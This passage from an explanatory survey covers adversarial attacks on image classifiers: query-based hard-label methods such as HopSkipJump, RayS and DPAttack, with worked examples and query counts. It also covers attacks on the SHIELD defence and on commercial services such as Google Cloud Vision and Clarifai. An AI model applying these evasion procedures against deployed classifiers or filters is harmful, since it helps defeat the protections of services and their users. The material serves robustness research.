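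An attacker can also do without an original picture. A norm cannot measure this kind of attack, because there is no original to subtract from the new picture. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures on which two hardened classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one might return "lion" and the other "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels for 1,008 such pictures. The majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, whereas each of the four classifiers matched people about half the time. The classifiers' average had to be half, because exactly one of the two classifiers agreed with the person on every picture. A fairer test used seventeen other hardened classifiers that had played no part in making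 the pictures. They agreed with people 67% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

### From the attacker's file to the classifier

Many systems process a picture before classifying it, and this can remove a perturbation. The simplest such step is rounding to the whole numbers that an 8-bit file stores, which removes any change of less than half a step. If an attacker spreads an ℓ2 change of 0.5 evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, each value changes by about a third of a step, and rounding removes the entire perturbation. An ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is eight steps, so rounding does not remove it.

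Resizing often averages neighbouring pixels, so raising one pixel by eight steps and lowering the next by eight cancels out, but a change that raises both survives. An attacker who sends files to the real service doesn't need to work this out, because the labels already reflect any rounding and resizing. A transfer attacker, however, has to guess how the service rounds and resizes images.

JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, describes each as a sum of wave patterns and stores the strength of each pattern approximately, usually losing fine detail first. SHIELD, a defence based on this effect, compresses different parts of a picture by different amounts and takes a majority vote among four networks. Its designers reported that an attacker unaware of the defence reduced accuracy by 16%, compared with 57% without it. Compression is a weak defence, however, against an attacker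 who plans for it. Cornelius and colleagues attacked SHIELD with full knowledge of it and a budget of 16/255, averaging over the compression levels to find changes that worked at all of them. SHIELD labelled only 17 of 1,000 pictures correctly and gave 643 the specific wrong label the attackers wanted.

Camera capture is harder to plan for. An attacker who prints a picture or alters a real object cannot exactly control the lighting, distance, angle or focus, which all affect the pixel values. A bold sticker is more likely to survive these variations than a faint pattern.

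### Surviving compression and escaping notice

An attacker may want a perturbation that survives compression, gets past automatic detectors and looks normal. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) tests four score-based attacks for all three properties. Each attack is meant to make a classifier label pictures of cats as "dog". SimBA changes individual pixel values, SimBA-DCT changes wave patterns, and Square Attack adds coloured squares. ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, estimates which changes raise the "dog" score, then blurs that estimate so that neighbouring pixels change together.

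The researchers compressed the altered pictures as JPEGs and counted a picture as surviving if it lost less than 0.05 of its "dog" score. They also trained a detector to recognise altered pictures by their wave patterns, using 150 pictures per attack, and asked 127 people to rate how altered the pictures looked on a scale from 0 ("not altered") to 3 ("very much visible").

| Attack | Lost less than 0.3 of score after JPEG | Survived JPEG | Detector score (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | Visibility ratings of 0 or 1 |
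|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 89.3% | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 4.0% | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 4.7% | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 26.7% | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

The 89% is the share of pictures that lost less than 0.3 of their score after compression, although Panebianco and colleagues describe it as ECLIPSE's success rate. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the "dog" score passes 0.5, and the median loss was 0.15, so many of these pictures may no longer have been classified as "dog". The 18.7% is a safer figure, and only slightly better than Square Attack's.

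The blurring seems to have helped, since only 0.7% of pictures survived without it. But more than half of the viewers who compared the two versions found the blurred one more visible. A coarse change survives compression better but is easier to see, so it is difficult to make a change that both survives and is hard to see. The tests also used different budgets, 0.1 for compression and detection and 0.05 for visibility, so no single set of pictures passed all three. Even the smaller budget is well above 8/255, or about 0.03.

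### Whether small changes also sway people

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that small changes to an image can slightly affect people's judgement, contrary to the assumption behind the use of norms. In one experiment, people saw two altered versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, and chose which looked more like a cat, without a time limit. Neural networks had computed one perturbation to suggest "cat" and the other to suggest a different class. With changes of two steps on the 255-point scale, people chose the version that the networks favoured 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A separate neural network chose it 85.3% of the time.

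The effect was too consistent across 389 people to be chance, but it was tiny, and the question forced people to look for a cat that wasn't there. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked what a single picture showed, people made few mistakes even at 16 steps. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people and networks agreed only weakly on adversarial images, and that their agreement fell to near chance once the experiments controlled for the choice of images and the answers on offer. Those experiments tested whether people could pick the network's label, which is harder than showing a slight preference between two versions of a picture.

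Perturbations designed with hardened networks can affect people much more strongly. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reports that low-norm changes strongly disrupted people's judgements or moved them to a chosen category. The original label may then be wrong even though the norm is small, and a classifier's new answer may match what people see.

### Whether attackers need invisible changes

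Gilmer and colleagues object that defence research has concentrated on a threat for which they could find no realistic example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and a driver who wants to avoid traffic cameras can cover the number plate with simulated mud. An attacker who can choose the image can also submit unaltered ones until the classifier gets one wrong. Hardening a classifier often makes it misclassify more unaltered images, which can make this attack easier.

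Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, accept that norm budgets match real threats poorly but defend them as a test. A budget defines exactly what a defence must withstand, so other researchers can disprove a claim that it does. Searching for the worst case also reveals rare failures that random testing would miss. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. They add that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Ian Goodfellow, who helped to introduce the small-budget test, is an author of both papers.

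That last step is most convincing when an attacker can upload files directly and so make any change the test allows. It is less convincing for a system fed by a camera, where a faint perturbation may not reach the classifier intact. A good result on the test proves much less than a bad one. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of hardened models, calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and the digit classifier that withstood every attack within its budget failed when someone drew a line across the picture.

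## How repeated queries locate the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels gets the same label from most queries. If a small change leaves a cat labelled "cat", the attacker can't tell whether a slightly larger change would have worked. The informative queries lie close to the decision boundary, so a perturbation sweep has to find the boundary and then stay near it.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) describes a procedure that most hard-label attacks share. The attacker starts with any image that the classifier mislabels, however different from the original, and measures how far the original must move toward that image before the label changes. The attacker then looks for a direction in which the label changes at a shorter distance, measures again, and repeats these steps until the change is within the allowed size or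 the queries run out.

### Measuring the distance along one line

A mislabelled starting picture is easy to find when any wrong label will do. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2018), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, set every pixel value at random and discarded any picture that still got the original label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, mixed more and more noise into the original until the label changed. In a targeted attack, the attacker usually starts with a genuine picture of the target class.

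The label changes somewhere on the straight line from the original to the starting picture. The attacker finds this point by binary search, the method that Lowd and Meek used against spam filters. The attacker queries the midpoint and continues in the half nearer the original if the classifier mislabels it, or in the other half if the label is still correct. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so ten queries locate the boundary to within 1/1,024 of the line's length. If the label changes several times along the line, the search finds only one crossing, which may not be the one nearest the original.

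### An example with two pixel values

Suppose a picture had only two pixel values. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to them, so that the original is at (0,0), and suppose the classifier gives the correct label as long as x₁ + 2x₂ is below 2. The distance to the boundary then depends on the direction:

| Direction | Meets the boundary at | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | (2,0) | 2 |
| (1,1) | (0.667, 0.667) | 0.943 |
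| (1,2) | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.894 |
| (1,−1) | never | none |

The direction (1,2) gives the minimum because it follows the weights of the linear score, and 2/√5 is 0.894.

The attacker doesn't know the weights, but does know that the classifier labels, say, the point (0, 0) correctly and (3, 0) incorrectly. The classifier labels the midpoint (1.5, 0) correctly, then (2.25, 0) incorrectly and (1.875, 0) correctly. Each query halves the interval that contains the boundary, so after ten queries the attacker knows that the boundary crosses this line at 2, give or take 0.003.

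The attacker needs only one query to check whether the boundary is closer in another direction. The attacker moves the same distance, 2, along (1,1) to (1.41, 1.41). The classifier mislabels this point, so the boundary must be nearer than 2 in that direction. The classifier correctly labels the point at distance 2 along (1,−1), so the attacker drops that direction. Hard-label attacks differ mostly in how they choose directions to check and how often they make a full measurement of the distance to the boundary.

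### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack relies almost entirely on checking one picture at a time. The attacker starts with a mislabelled picture and takes a small random step that keeps its distance from the original picture the same, then a smaller step towards the original. If the classifier still returns a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new picture. Otherwise, the attacker returns to the previous picture and tries another random step.

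The attacker adjusts the length of the steps during the walk. If the boundary is flat, about half of the random sideways steps should stay on the mislabelled side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the curve of the boundary, so the attacker shortens them. The step towards the original also has to shrink as the picture gets closer to it, and the walk ends when that step is almost zero.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, averaged over 20 images. Each query is one run of the network, called a forward pass. DeepFool, which uses gradients, needed about 7 forward passes and 37 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's final perturbations were about as small as those of the gradient attacks. They changed a typical pixel value by less than a tenth of a step on the 255-point scale, so rounding to whole steps would erase them.

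Far fewer queries were enough to make the change hard to see. In one example from the paper, the typical (root-mean-square) change fell from about 23 steps after 1,053 queries to 3.3 after 3,470 and 1.7 after 8,272. In a targeted example, the attacker started with a picture of a Dalmatian and gradually changed it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, people could see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as "Dalmatian".

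### Averaging random directions

The Boundary Attack throws away every step that fails, although a failed step also shows where the boundary runs. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses both kinds of answer. The attacker first reaches the boundary by binary search, arriving at a point x that the classifier only just mislabels. The attacker then draws B random directions u₁ to u_B, each of length 1, takes a tiny step δ from x in each direction, and averages the directions according to the answers:

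v = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

Here φ is +1 if the classifier mislabels the point and −1 if it gives the correct label. (In a targeted attack, φ is +1 only for the target label.) Multiplying by φ keeps directions that lead deeper into the mislabelled region and reverses those that lead out of it. The average of the resulting directions, v, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which is the gradient direction a white-box attacker could compute.

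In the two-value example, suppose the attacker is at (2,0) and tests four directions: right, up, diagonally up to the right and diagonally down to the right. The first three give a wrong label and the last gives the correct one, so the attacker reverses the last direction. The four directions then sum to (1, 2.41), which is close to the true direction (1,2). The first two alone sum to (1,1).

The attacker next takes a long step along v, halving the step if the result is no longer mislabelled. A binary search towards the original then returns to the boundary. In the example, the first step has length 2 and leads to (2.77, 1.85). The search ends at (0.86, 0.57), so one round cuts the distance to the original from 2 to 1.03. HopSkipJump starts with 100 random directions per round and uses more in later rounds, when the estimate must be more accurate.

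Sign-OPT reaches nearly the same formula by a different route. It treats the distance to the boundary as a function of the direction θ and tries to reduce it. An earlier attack, OPT, estimated the slope of this function by measuring the distance along many slightly altered directions, with a binary search for each. Sign-OPT uses a single query to check whether each altered direction θ + r brings the boundary closer, then averages the directions r, each with a plus or minus sign depending on the result. Liu and colleagues give 200 as the usual number of directions per estimate. Debenedetti and colleagues counted each attack's queries on ResNet-50 and found that distance measurements made up 98% of the total for OPT, 23% for Sign-OPT and 7% for HopSkipJump.

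### Flipping the signs of blocks

An attacker who changes every value by the same amount, as in the fast gradient sign method, only has to choose which values to raise and which to lower. RayS searches among these sign patterns. It begins with a plus for every value, which brightens the whole picture, and measures the distance at which the label flips. It then reverses the signs in one half of the list of values. If one query shows that the new pattern flips the label at the current distance, RayS keeps the pattern and measures the new, shorter distance. Otherwise, it restores the old signs. After trying both halves, it repeats the process with quarters, eighths and so on.

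In the two-value example, the pattern (−1, 1) flips the label once each value has moved by 2. Reversing the first sign gives (1, 1). The classifier mislabels the point (2, 2), so the new pattern is better. A binary search finds that it flips the label with a change of only 0.667 per value.

Starting with large blocks helps because neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction. A block fails when about half its values should go up and half should go down, because their effects cancel out. The attacker then has to split it, and each further level of splitting doubles the number of blocks to test.

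*ADBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of the distance measurements. Early in a sweep, nearly every pattern is far outside the budget, so its exact distance isn't useful. The attacker reverses two neighbouring blocks separately, which gives two candidate patterns, and tests both at the same distance. Suppose the best distance so far is 0.6, and the candidates start to flip the label at 0.28 and 0.45. Both flip it at 0.6, but only the better one flips it at 0.3, so the attacker keeps that pattern, records 0.3 as its distance and moves on after four queries. Measuring both distances to within 0.001 would have taken about 20 queries.

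A variant of ADBA replaces the midpoint with the median distance at which patterns typically flip the label. Wang and colleagues report that this variant needs four queries on average to separate two patterns. Half of all patterns flip the label before the median and half after it, so two independent patterns fall on opposite sides half the time. The attacker therefore needs two tests on average, with two queries each.

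### Searching along a semicircle

SurFree and CGBA, two attacks for the ℓ2 norm, use the fact that a decision boundary often looks flat up close. As Swaminathan and Akgün (2025) explain in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, the line from the original image to the nearest point on a flat boundary meets that boundary at a right angle. In a plane containing the original image and one known boundary point, the nearest boundary point must therefore lie on the circle whose diameter joins those two points.

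If the original is at (0,0) and the known point is at (2,0), this circle has its centre at (1,0) and a radius of 1. It crosses the boundary again at (0.4, 0.8), which is 0.894 from the original, so one search along the semicircle finds the nearest boundary point. A real picture has far more than two dimensions, and the search finds only the nearest point within the chosen plane. SurFree tries one plane after another, while CGBA first estimates the boundary's orientation using an average like HopSkipJump's, then uses that estimate to choose the plane.

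### What confidence scores add

A score-based attacker can tell from the score whether a change helped, even when the label stays the same, so they don't have to search for the boundary. The simplest method uses finite differences. In the two-value example, the score x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 is −2 at the original, −1.9 at (0.1, 0) and −1.8 at (0, 0.1). These three queries are enough to calculate the slopes, 1 and 2, and then the best direction and the exact distance to the boundary.

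For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the same method would take about 150,000 queries for one gradient. Attackers therefore measure the slope along a limited number of random directions, or use methods that don't need slopes. Square Attack, for example, places a coloured square at a random position and keeps it only if the correct label's lead over the others shrinks. Like the Boundary Attack, it works by trial and error, but it can start from the original picture, and nearly every query gives a usable comparison.

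Finite differences depend on tiny changes in the score. Brendel and colleagues point out that a defender can disrupt these estimates by adding randomness to the model or by making the scores flat around each image. A label-only attack is less sensitive to flat scores because it relies only on where the label changes.

### Query counts up to 2023

Debenedetti and colleagues ran the main attacks against the same ResNet-50 on ImageNet and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to reach a set distance. An ℓ2 distance of 10, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about 6.6 steps out of 255, so the two distances are comparable in overall size.

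| Attack | Distance to reach | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 9,731 |
| Boundary Attack | ℓ2 of 10 | 4,555 |
| Sign-OPT | ℓ2 of 10 | 2,873 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ2 of 10 | 1,752 |
| HopSkipJump | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 |
| RayS | ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 328 |

The Boundary Attack needed 1.2 million queries to converge but only a few thousand here, because the attacker could stop once the change to the image was small enough. RayS needed less than a tenth as many queries as HopSkipJump under the same limit on how much any pixel could change (the ℓ∞ budget).

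Targeted attacks need many more queries than attacks that accept any wrong label. When Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the untargeted attack's median ℓ2 distance from the original image was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. With a randomly chosen target label, it was 72 after 1,000 queries and 10.95 after 20,000. The targeted attack thus needed about twenty times as many queries to get roughly as close.

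### Results from 2025 and 2026

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, at least for untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues use a different starting pattern, which takes no queries to build. Their attack measures which coarse and fine wave patterns vary most within the picture, generates random noise with the same mixture, and keeps only the sign of each value. On ResNet-50, a typical starting pattern flipped the label at an ℓ∞ change of 0.069, compared with 0.533 for the uniform brightening that RayS starts from. The attack then flips the signs in connected stretches of the pattern instead of in RayS's fixed blocks.

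For targeted attacks under the ℓ∞ norm, the main difficulty is finding any sign pattern that leads to the chosen label. RayS's uniform brightening eventually turns a picture white, and a white picture rarely gets that label. GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, starts with a picture of the target class and rotates it, crops it, shifts its colours or adds noise. It then takes the signs of the difference between this picture and the original, and uses one query to test whether the resulting pattern reaches the target label. Using varied candidates greatly improves the chance of finding a pattern that works. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, sets of 200 varied patterns contained at least one that worked in 55% of trials, compared with 6% for patterns generated by RayS.

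The next table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded within 5,000 queries. None of the networks had a defence, and the medians include only successful attempts.

| Attack and source | Network and pictures | Goal | ℓ∞ budget | Success | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 39 |
| ADBA, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 102 |
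| RayS, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50, ImageNet | any wrong label | 0.05 | 100% | 263 |
| GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | chosen label | 0.03 | 81.0% | 1,300 |
| GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | chosen label | 0.03 | 30.4% | 2,188 |
| GuidedRay, Yuan and colleagues | DenseNet-121, ImageNet | chosen label | 0.2 | 40.2% | 645 |

The median of 39 queries depends on allowing a fairly large change to the picture. The limit of 0.05 is almost 13 steps out of 255, compared with the usual 8, and the starting pattern is often already close to that limit. Some pictures are much harder than others, which raised the mean to 180 queries. With a limit of 50 queries, the attack succeeded on 55% of the 200 test pictures, compared with 22.5% for ADBA.

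It is less clear why the starting pattern works so well. Liu and colleagues argue that networks are most sensitive to the wave patterns that vary most in natural pictures. They found strong correlations between sensitivity and variation for a vision transformer, but for ResNet-50 the correlation was only 0.03 in the brightness channel, which affects the output much more than the colour channels do. Their explanation therefore doesn't fit ResNet-50, the network in the table, very well, even though the attack works well on it.

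The targeted result on ImageNet needs even more caution, since a budget of 0.2 allows every value to move by up to 51 steps, and anyone would notice a change that large. When the attacker had 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, GuidedRay succeeded on 77.4% of pictures within the same budget, so the number of example pictures made almost as much difference as the choice of algorithm.

Under the ℓ2 norm, researchers usually report the distance that remains after a fixed number of queries. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added momentum to Sign-OPT, so that each new direction also depends on the trend of earlier ones. They tested the resulting attack, ARS-OPT, on the Inception-v4 network with 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. At this size, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows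 an ℓ2 distance of up to 16.2.

| Attack | Any wrong label, 2,000 queries | Any wrong label, 10,000 queries | Chosen label, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| CGBA-H | 15.1 | 4.1 | 11.6 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| ARS-OPT with coarse changes only | 25.0 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| ARS-OPT with two substitute models | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.3 |

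CGBA-H is a version of CGBA for targeted attacks. Momentum alone gave no advantage over Sign-OPT after 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, but it helped in targeted ones. The version in the last row takes additional directions from two substitute models, so it combines a sweep with a transfer attack. It was by far the best at 2,000 queries, but in targeted attacks the substitutes had almost no effect by the end.

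CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions, was more resistant. Xu and colleagues counted an untargeted attack as successful if the ℓ2 distance fell below a threshold that depends on picture size, about 12.3 for 224 by 224 pixels. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of pictures and ARS-OPT on 30.7%. With two substitute models, the success rate was 78.8%.

Swaminathan and Akgün focused on the first few hundred queries of a targeted attack. Their method starts from a picture of the target class and blends it towards the original everywhere except along its edges, because networks rely heavily on edges to recognise objects. It works first on the whole picture and then on small patches. It needed 251 queries on average to remove 60% of the distance between the two pictures, while the next best attack needed 845. The change was still far from hidden after 1,000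 queries against ResNet-50, when the median ℓ2 distance was 41, more than three times what a budget of 8/255 allows. The distance fell within that budget only between 5,000 and 10,000 queries, after the method had switched to CGBA-H, and by then an older attack was doing equally well.

The comparisons in these papers are sometimes unfair to older attacks. Swaminathan and Akgün report that HopSkipJump was still at a median distance of 79.6 after 20,000 targeted queries on ResNet-50, where its designers had reported 10.95. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 21% of pictures within 5,000 queries at a budget of 0.05. Its designers reported a median distance of 0.017 after that many queries, so it had succeeded on more than half of their pictures. The test pictures differed, but gaps this large suggest that the later researchers ran a weaker version of the attack or chose poor settings.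 The figures for RayS agree much better across papers, with a median of 263 queries at a budget of 0.05 and 328 at the smaller budget of 8/255.

### How little one label reveals

A query that only confirms or rejects a guess yields at most one bit of information. The best sign pattern for a 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528 pluses and minuses, so an attacker would need at least that many yes-or-no answers to learn an arbitrary pattern completely. An attacker who succeeds after 39 queries has learned at most 39 bits from them. The rest of the perturbation comes from what the attack's designers already knew about images and networks.

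A partly correct pattern is usually enough to fool a classifier. Liu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the right signs for the 20% to 30% of values with the steepest gradients fooled networks on more than 70% of images.

Most queries yield less than one bit of information, since an answer yields a full bit only if both outcomes are equally likely, as they are close to the boundary. If HopSkipJump sampled even slightly too far inside the mislabelled region, nearly all the samples would get a wrong label and their average would be useless. Chen and colleagues therefore make the binary search much more precise than one part in 1,000. Their formula for the ℓ2 norm gives about 26 queries per search for an image of this size.

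The same formula makes the test step δ equal to the current distance divided by the number of pixel values. At a distance of 10, the step is about 0.00007 for the whole picture, so small that rounding would erase it. The published query counts are based on a classifier that accepts unrounded numbers. An attacker who has to upload ordinary files would need larger steps and get rougher estimates.

### The number of dimensions

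Xu and colleagues calculated how well an average of yes-or-no answers matches the true gradient. If the attacker tests q random directions at right angles to one another in a picture with d values, and the boundary is flat, then

expected squared cosine = (1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

A cosine of 1 would mean that the estimate matches the right direction perfectly. With 200 directions and 150,528 values, the typical cosine is only 0.029, which puts the estimate more than 88 degrees from the right direction, or almost perpendicular to it.

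The estimate is still much better than a random guess. The distance to a flat boundary along any direction equals the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the shortest path. In the two-value example, the cosine between (1,1) and (1,2) is 0.949, and 0.894/0.949 gives the 0.943 in the table. An attacker who picks a random direction in a picture with 150,528 values typically has to go 388 times the shortest distance, the same factor as for the coin-toss perturbation of a linear score. One estimate from 200 queries reduces the factor to about 34.

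The formula also explains why Sign-OPT replaced OPT. If the attacker measured the slope exactly along each of 200 directions, the expected squared cosine would be 200/d, and the factor would fall to 27. At ten queries per measurement, this would take 2,000 queries. Using the same 2,000 queries for single yes-or-no checks lowers the factor to 11, because each check adds almost two-thirds as much to the expected squared cosine as an exact measurement does and takes a tenth of the queries.

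Since the squared cosine grows in proportion to the number of queries, halving the distance should take about four times as many. HopSkipJump did better in its designers' tests, where five times as many queries cut the untargeted distance on ImageNet from 9.75 to 2.30. A flat boundary is therefore only a rough model of a real sweep, but it explains why large images take many queries to attack. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the same 200 queries give a typical cosine of 0.20.

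Attackers can search fewer dimensions by considering only some kinds of change. The coarse version of ARS-OPT draws its random directions as 56 by 56 pixel images and enlarges them, which cuts the dimensions from 268,203 to 9,408. This excludes all fine patterns, but after 10,000 untargeted queries the coarse version got within 3.9 of the original, while the full version was at 9.3. RayS's blocks have a similar effect, as do the connected stretches used by Liu and colleagues, which number between 6,000 and 20,000 in an ImageNet picture. By a normal approximation, an attacker guessing blindly would have to draw about 46 million random sign patterns for a CIFAR-10 picture to have an even chance of finding one with a cosine of 0.1, which is half the cosine that averaging 200 answers gives.

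### The curvature of the boundary

An estimate made at one point of the boundary is valid elsewhere only if the boundary stays flat. Chen and colleagues proved that the cosine between HopSkipJump's expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

S is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, and L limits how fast the gradient of S can change. When the boundary is sharply curved, L is large relative to the gradient, and the attacker has to use a smaller test step δ. The same term includes d, the number of values in the image, so the same curvature requires smaller steps in a larger image. With smaller steps, the attacker has to be closer to the boundary, which makes each binary search longer.

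Curvature can also make a sweep end at a boundary point that isn't the closest one. Suppose the classifier in the two-value example also mislabels everything to the left of x₁ = −0.5. The closest error is then only 0.5 away, in the direction (−1,0). An attacker who starts at (3,0) and improves the direction in small steps will still end at (0.4, 0.8), because every small change from there increases the distance. HopSkipJump's convergence proof guarantees only a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, and there may be several such points.

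Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one picture, and the runs ended at two different perturbations, one about 1.5 times as large as the other. Both were tiny, so the difference hardly mattered. It matters more in targeted attacks, where the region with the chosen label may be small and far away. Chen and colleagues suspect that a poorly chosen starting picture sometimes leaves HopSkipJump stuck far from the original. Starting again from another picture can help, but it requires a new sweep. When researchers use a sweep to test a defence, the distance it finds is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error.

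## Results against classifiers in real use

Most of the query counts so far come from networks that researchers downloaded and ran on their own computers, with unlimited queries and knowledge of the full list of labels. Far fewer tests have used classifiers that companies sell or build into products. Small changes also flipped the labels of these classifiers, but the tests used few pictures, and it is often unclear what an attacker would have gained from the wrong label.

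### Commercial services from 2016 to 2018

The earliest attacks on commercial services were transfer attacks. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) points out the limits of two of them. In 2016 and 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers hosted by Google, Amazon and MetaMind. But customers train their own models on the Google service, and Papernot's team had trained theirs on small datasets such as handwritten digits. Another team attacked Clarifai, which sells ready-trained image recognition, with pictures built entirely on substitute models, and only 18% of the team's targeted examples also worked on Clarifai.

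Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack, the random walk along the decision boundary, directly on two Clarifai models, without a substitute model. One recognised over 500 brands and the other over 10,000 celebrities. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the name with the highest score. The researchers reduced several photographs with a clear logo or face to 100 by 100 pixels, and counted the attack as a success if the model returned a different name or none. In the ten examples they show, the brand model returned the wrong brand for one of the five logos and "No Logo" for the other four, which is the result a seller of counterfeit goods would want from a trademark filter. The celebrity model identified all five faces as someone else.

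Most of the changes were much larger than on research networks. A typical pixel value moved by 8 to 25 steps on the 255-point scale, compared with less than a tenth of a step on ResNet-50. Some altered pictures had slightly visible noise, though Brendel and colleagues judged most of them nearly indistinguishable from the originals. A few logos, including Shell's and SAP's, needed a change as small as those on the research networks, equivalent to moving about 200 of the picture's 30,000 values by one step each. Brendel and colleagues give no query counts for Clarifai, so the changes may have been larger because its models were more robust or because the sweeps stopped earlier.

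In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues made Google Cloud Vision label an altered photograph of skiers "dog". The service returned up to ten labels per picture, each with a score, from a list of several thousand that Google had not published. They started with a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to resemble the skiers photograph, using the score for "dog" to keep that label in the results. The final picture looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the skiers photograph by more than 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 25 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

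This was a single picture, and they give no query count for it. Their tests on an ImageNet network suggest how many queries such an attack might take. With a perturbation budget of 0.05 and access to only the top label and its score, the method made the network predict a randomly chosen label for 94% of 1,000 pictures, with a median of about 50,000 queries. Without the score, it succeeded on 90% of 100 pictures, but the median rose to 2.7 million.

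Google's result for the altered picture of skiers also shows why success is hard to define on such a service. The top label was "dog" at 91%, but "snow" still scored 84%, "winter" 67% and "ice" 65%. A program that uses only the top label would file the picture under dogs, while one that searches all the labels for "snow" would still find the picture.

### Four services in 2026

Commercial services have not become noticeably harder to fool. Liu and colleagues tried their label-only attack, DPAttack, on Google Cloud Vision, Imagga and the image-labelling services of Tencent and Baidu. They drew the pictures at random from ImageNet and counted any wrong label as a success. Because queries cost money, they compared DPAttack only with ADBA, the earlier attack that did best in their other tests. The table gives the share of pictures on which each attack succeeded, with the median number of queries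 in brackets.

| Service | DPAttack, budget 0.05 | ADBA, budget 0.05 | DPAttack, budget 0.1 | ADBA, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 100% (23) | 83% (61) | 100% (16) | 99% (41) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 100% (21) | 53% (26) | 100% (15) | 68% (24) |
| Tencent | 75% (23) | 33% (25) | 97% (17) | 56% (33) |
| Baidu | 90% (21) | 65% (25) | 99% (16) | 80% (24) |

This version of DPAttack uses about 15 queries per picture to choose the coarseness of its starting pattern. At the larger budget, its median query counts were 15 to 17, so the label of a typical picture flipped almost as soon as the search began. A version with a fixed coarseness had medians of 4 to 14. At this budget an attacker hardly has to search for the boundary, because a well-chosen noise pattern already crosses it, but a change of 25 steps is easy to see.

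ADBA's success rates were probably lower because of a low limit on queries. It needed a median of 102 queries on ResNet-50, but its successful attempts on Google, Tencent and Baidu averaged only 26 to 35, which suggests that attempts needing more queries reached the limit and counted as failures.

Google's service looks easier to fool than ResNet-50, the research network. At a budget of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on every picture on Google's service with an average of 19 queries, compared with 180 on ResNet-50. Overlapping labels may explain much of the difference. In 2018 the service labelled the unaltered skiers both "skiing" and "ski". If a test counts any change in the top label as a success, a switch between these two counts, although it doesn't help an attacker. The 2026 figures are therefore better evidence of how unstable the top label is than of how often an attacker could get a useful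 wrong answer.

Researchers also have reasons to keep such tests small. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing a service this way may technically break its terms of use. They paid for their queries and kept the number low. They were notifying the four companies, but they describe the problem as a general weakness of neural networks, not a bug in one product.

### How deployed systems differ from research models

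The usual measure of robustness is the share of altered test pictures that a network still labels correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how this measure applies to deployed vision models. An attacker on a deployed system seldom faces a single fixed network, and the service may also resize or compress a picture before classifying it.

The company can also change the model without notice. Google, for instance, has upgraded Chrome's phishing detector and added a neural network that classifies images. After such a change, a finished adversarial example may stop working, and an attacker in the middle of a sweep has to find the boundary again. Published results go out of date for the same reason. The image of skiers fooled the 2018 version of Google Cloud Vision, which may have little in common with the service that Liu and colleagues tested.

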